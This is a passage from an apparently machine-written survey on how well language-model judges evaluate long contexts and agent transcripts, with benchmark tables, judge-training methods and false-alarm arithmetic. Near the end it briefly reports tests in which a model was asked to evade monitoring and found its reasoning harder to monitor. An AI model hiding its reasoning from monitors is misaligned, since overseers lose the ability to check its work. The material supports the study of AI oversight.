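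For an error like this one, recall is roughly

recall = q · f · c

where q is the chance that the judge thinks to check the refund's destination, f is the chance that it then finds both steps, and c is the chance that it recognises the conflict. With q at 60% and c at 95%, raising f from 90% to a perfect 100% raises recall only from 51% to 57%. An experimenter could estimate the three factors by asking all three questions about the same transcript and its clean twin.

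Larger context windows help when the input would otherwise be cut. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges of code were more accurate when the whole prompt fit in their window. But even on prompts that fit, most judges fell short of the best model. SWE-RM's gains from larger windows also came at least partly from scoring attempts it had previously skipped.

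### Long-RewardBench

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, October 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, a test of judges on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its 1,900 items cover seven kinds of task, including questions about long documents, summaries, citations, code and safety. Each item has a question, a long context and two to four responses. In 1,000 items the judge picks the better of two responses, and in the other 900 it ranks the responses.

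The correct choices come from automatic scores, such as a summary's word overlap with a reference. In half of the pairs, the same model wrote both responses, but it wrote the worse one from a damaged input, such as one with part of the context missing. The judge therefore uses the long text as background for comparing two short answers to a known question. This is more like checking whether the refund went where the customer wanted than auditing the whole conversation.

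Tang and colleagues first tested four open models on two of the tasks, with 150 pairs in each of seven length ranges. Most models did well below 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing, and none scored consistently above it at greater lengths.

Results vary more across the full set of pairs. The table shows judges' accuracy by context length, including that of two small judges before and after the training described below.

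| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61% | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Con-J 7B | 65% | 55% | 27% | 17% | 19% | 1% |
| Con-J 7B, trained | 65% | 55% | 55% | 48% | 53% | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 48% | 35% | 23% | 45% | 25% |
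| Qwen3 8B, trained | 60% | 52% | 56% | 53% | 65% | 87% |

Llama 3.3 70B, one of the four models in the first experiment, scored 75% here at 4,000 tokens, so the sudden drop at that length doesn't apply to every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B did best on the longest contexts, probably because the mix of tasks changes with length. Questions about a single document make up 4% of the benchmark's 4,000-token items but 45% of its 128,000-token ones. Safety items, where Gemini got only 37.9% of the pairs right, make up 24% of the shortest group and don't appear at 32,000 tokens or above. As with natural agent runs, comparing these columns doesn't isolate the effect of length.

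### How a judge can score below chance

A judge that picked between two responses at random would be right half of the time, so a score near zero needs another explanation. On long inputs, Tang and colleagues found that judges often broke the required answer format, ignored the context or wrote an explanation that contradicted their own verdict. An answer without a usable verdict counts as wrong, so

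score = u · a

where u is the share of answers with a usable verdict and a is the accuracy of those verdicts. A judge that is right 80% of the time but returns a usable verdict only half of the time scores 40%. Gemma 2's window holds about 8,000 tokens, so its zeros from 16,000 tokens up probably mean that it couldn't take the input. A developer who sees a score below chance should therefore count the usable verdicts before concluding that the judge reads badly.

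Two benchmarks from 2026 found the main decline at greater lengths. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, judges of whole trajectories were fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply past 32,000, where several fell below chance. *MemoryRewardBench*, which tests how well judges evaluate models' memory management, found that most judges stayed above 50% up to 64,000 tokens, but past 32,000 many gave inconsistent verdicts when the two candidates swapped places. Even a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, collapsed at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

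### Training a judge for long inputs

Simply extending a judge's context window worked poorly. Tang and colleagues extended the window of Con-J, a 7-billion-parameter judge, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens using either YaRN, which rescales the model's position encoding without further training, or fine-tuning on long examples. Both methods improved its long-context results somewhat, but lowered its accuracy on short inputs and left it with a strong length-related bias at 128,000 tokens.

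Their own method has two stages:

1. **Learn verdicts made from short text.** Software picks out the passages that matter in a long context, and a strong model judges the responses from those passages alone. The software then puts the other passages back, and the judge learns to give the same verdict from the full text. Ordinary short examples in the training mix preserve its accuracy on short inputs.
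2. **Make the verdict match the explanation.** Several strong judges score each response separately, and a majority vote picks the consensus. Further training makes explanations that support the consensus verdict more likely and inconsistent ones less likely.

Training used about 3.75 billion tokens and took at most 36 hours on eight GPUs. Average accuracy on pairs rose from 30.7% to 58.4% for Con-J and from 38.4% to 62.1% for Qwen3 8B, about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.1%. On RewardBench, a test with short inputs, Con-J stayed at about 84%, but Qwen3 8B fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

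Much of the improvement may come from returning usable verdicts more often. Con-J gained almost nothing at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens it rose from 17% to 48%, which it could have reached by answering in the right format and guessing. But its 74% at 128,000 tokens is clearly better than guessing.

The trained judge also produced useful training data. Tang and colleagues had it choose the better of two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, then fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers. The model improved on long-document tasks. Choices made by a judge trained on short inputs did not provide effective supervision.

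### The same benchmark a year later

In November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* retested judges on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench, with contexts from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The judges included decision models such as Jev, which answer fixed-choice questions with probabilities in a single pass and write no text. The columns by length cover the 216 pairs that fit within the limit of Kev-4B, a small decision model. The number of pairs at each length is in brackets. The last column covers all 243 pairs and counts missing answers as wrong.

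| Judge | 4K (59) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) | All 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 81.3% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% | 73.0% |
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 70.8% |
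| pplx-decider 1.2 | 76.3% | 71.2% | 58.3% | 65.9% | 88.9% | 70.8% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% | 55.6% |

GPT-5.6 showed no clear decline with length. Its score of above 80% is well above any judge's average in 2025, so strong models have improved a great deal at this task, although the samples differ. Kev-4B matched the larger judges at 4,000 tokens but scored about 20 points lower at 8,000. Jev and pplx-decider declined less steeply but scored more than 10 points below GPT-5.6 overall.

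The test is small. GPT-5.6's scores at the first four lengths have margins of error of 9 to 13 points, and even the full set has only 17 pairs at 64,000 tokens. The labels for which response is better come from automatic scores, and they may also limit how well judges do. Opus 5.5 was the best judge on JudgeBench, scoring 94.7% on short pairs with checkable answers, but here it did no better than Haiku, a smaller model. It already trailed GPT-5.6 at 8,000 tokens, so it may simply disagree with the labels.

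Some failures in the retest came from a limited context window rather than poor judgment. The decision model d1-ultra rejected 92 of the pairs because they exceeded its 32,000-token window. It scored 45.9% overall but 73.8% on the pairs it answered. A larger window would prevent the rejections, but even 73.8% is below GPT-5.6's score.

### What the newest models can retrieve

Developers of leading models usually report retrieval scores for long inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results on an eight-needle test, in which the model has to reproduce the reply to one of eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and 1 million tokens, compared with 73.8% in the longer range for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, suggested that OpenAI may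 have overcome a persistent challenge of long context. GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced the model, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

GraphWalks tests more than retrieval. The model reads a long list of links between the nodes of a network and answers questions about them. Agentpedia, a website that summarises Anthropic's system card, reports scores for Mythos 5, which belongs to the same class as Claude Fable 5. At 1 million tokens, Mythos 5 reached an F1 of 97.5% at listing the nodes that link directly to a given one. On breadth-first search, which means following links outward from a starting node, it scored 91.1% at 256,000 tokens and 79.4% at 1 million. The older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9% and 68.1% at the same lengths.

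Neither test involves judging. The breadth-first search is closer to what a judge must do with steps 4 and 31, because it requires the model to combine scattered items. But the question still specifies the starting point and the operation. In terms of the formula above, these results show that f is now high in the best models, but they provide little evidence about q. The frontier models that Martin and Roger tested missed far more target actions after 800,000 tokens of unrelated activity, even though they were looking for a specified kind of action.

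Some current models also still have trouble finding information in long texts. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on questions about such texts. On one set of questions, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% for texts of around 20,000. On another set, all three models did worst when the sentence with the answer was near the middle of the text, the same U-shaped pattern that Liu and colleagues found in 2023.

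### When agents stop searching too early

Long inputs can also lead a model to stop working on a task early. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models that search for answers to hard questions. The models had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, but long before filling them, they often gave up or offered an answer that they labeled uncertain. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs on one benchmark this way.

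These failures became more common as runs grew longer and as a larger share of their steps were unsuccessful. The increase with length also appeared among runs with similar shares of unsuccessful steps, so harder questions alone probably don't explain it. Telling GLM-4.7 to continue, up to twice per run, lowered its rate of these failures only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Replacing the history with a summary whenever it reached 32,000 tokens worked much better, cutting the surrender rate to 1.4% and raising the share of correct answers from 33.8% to 49.0%. The agent also made more than twice as many tool calls, and 41.6% of its runs ended without any answer. So some runs that used to end in surrender ran out of turns instead.

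Xia and colleagues studied agents, not judges, and their results are more relevant to judges that search a log over many turns than to single-pass judges, which have no search to abandon. Raj and colleagues found that further turns did help judges on long logs, but they specifically prompted the judges for evidence not yet examined. A judge that has stopped making progress might do better with a fresh context and notes on what it has already checked than with another instruction to keep looking.

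Xia and colleagues used their own judge to classify how each run ended, but gave it only the question, the correct answer, the agent's answer and the agent's last stretch of reasoning. Its labels matched human labels on 98.7% of 300 runs. A judge doesn't need the long transcript when a developer can ask it such a narrow question.

### What reasoning adds

Reasoning improves judging when the hard part is working something out. The scores below, from *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compare the same models with and without reasoning. In the best-of-16 test, the judge ranks 16 answers to a mathematics, science or knowledge question and must put a correct one first.

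| Judge | Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | JudgeBench (short pairs) | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | JudgeBench (short pairs) | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | Best of 16 answers | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | Long-RewardBench (243 pairs) | 81.3% | 82.7% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.6 judged only about three more of the long pairs correctly. Noisy labels could be hiding a larger benefit, but Duan, Lin and colleagues found the same contrast on a different benchmark. Reasoning raised the overall accuracy of open models by six to nine points but barely improved their accuracy on questions about long documents. The two most accurate of 25 configurations on those questions were decision models that write no reasoning.

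One explanation is that reasoning mainly helps a judge work out the right answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, 11 of the 14 decision models given a short reference answer scored 90% to 93% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. If the answer is already in the input, the judge has less to work out and mostly has to find the right passage.

Judging agent transcripts requires both long context and reasoning. In Fan and colleagues' short runs, reasoning raised step accuracy for every pair of models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* shortened AgentRewardBench's web runs before judging them, and reasoning raised GPT-5.6's AUROC on those runs only from 0.907 to 0.918.

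In principle, reasoning could also help with the refund error because it comes after the whole transcript and can draw on steps 4 and 31 together. A judge that listed the customer's instructions in its reasoning and checked each one would be more likely to notice the store credit. But if it only retold the main events, it could mention the refund and the success message without returning to step 4. Reasoning also can't restore a passage lost to cutting or summarizing, and on JudgeBench it doubled GPT-5.6's cost per verdict.

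### Are transcripts growing as fast as judges improve?

Stronger models seem to be closing the gap. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gives agents the same kinds of task with increasingly long descriptions of their environment. Most models scored above 70% at 8,000 tokens. In the longer settings, frontier models were two to three times as accurate as open ones, so better models do handle long inputs better. GPT-5.6's scores also stayed steady up to 64,000 tokens. Many transcripts also have a natural limit on their length, however much models improve. Customers won't exchange thousands of messages about a refund, so a judge that can audit 100,000 tokens well would cover almost all support conversations.

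The record of an autonomous run can be longer than the context window of the model that produced it. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can keep notes when its window fills, continue in a new window and search the earlier ones. If an agent fills a million-token window three times, a judge based on the same model can't read the whole run in a single pass. The judge could use notes and searches as the agent did, but its verdict would then depend on what it searched for.

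Newer transcripts may also contain less evidence per step. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that ask the model to evade monitoring. It attributes this partly to Astra solving problems with fewer written steps. A judge that reads an agent's reasoning to learn why the agent chose store credit may find no explanation there.

As agents make fewer mistakes, a judge needs a lower false-alarm rate for its flags to stay reliable. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes lost track of a user's original constraints when new messages arrived, and that Astra does so less. Suppose a judge catches 80% of faulty transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 5% of transcripts are faulty, 46% of its flags are right. If better agents reduce the faulty share to 1%, only 14% are right. To get back to 46%, the judge would have to cut its false-alarm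 rate to about 1%, on transcripts that may be longer.
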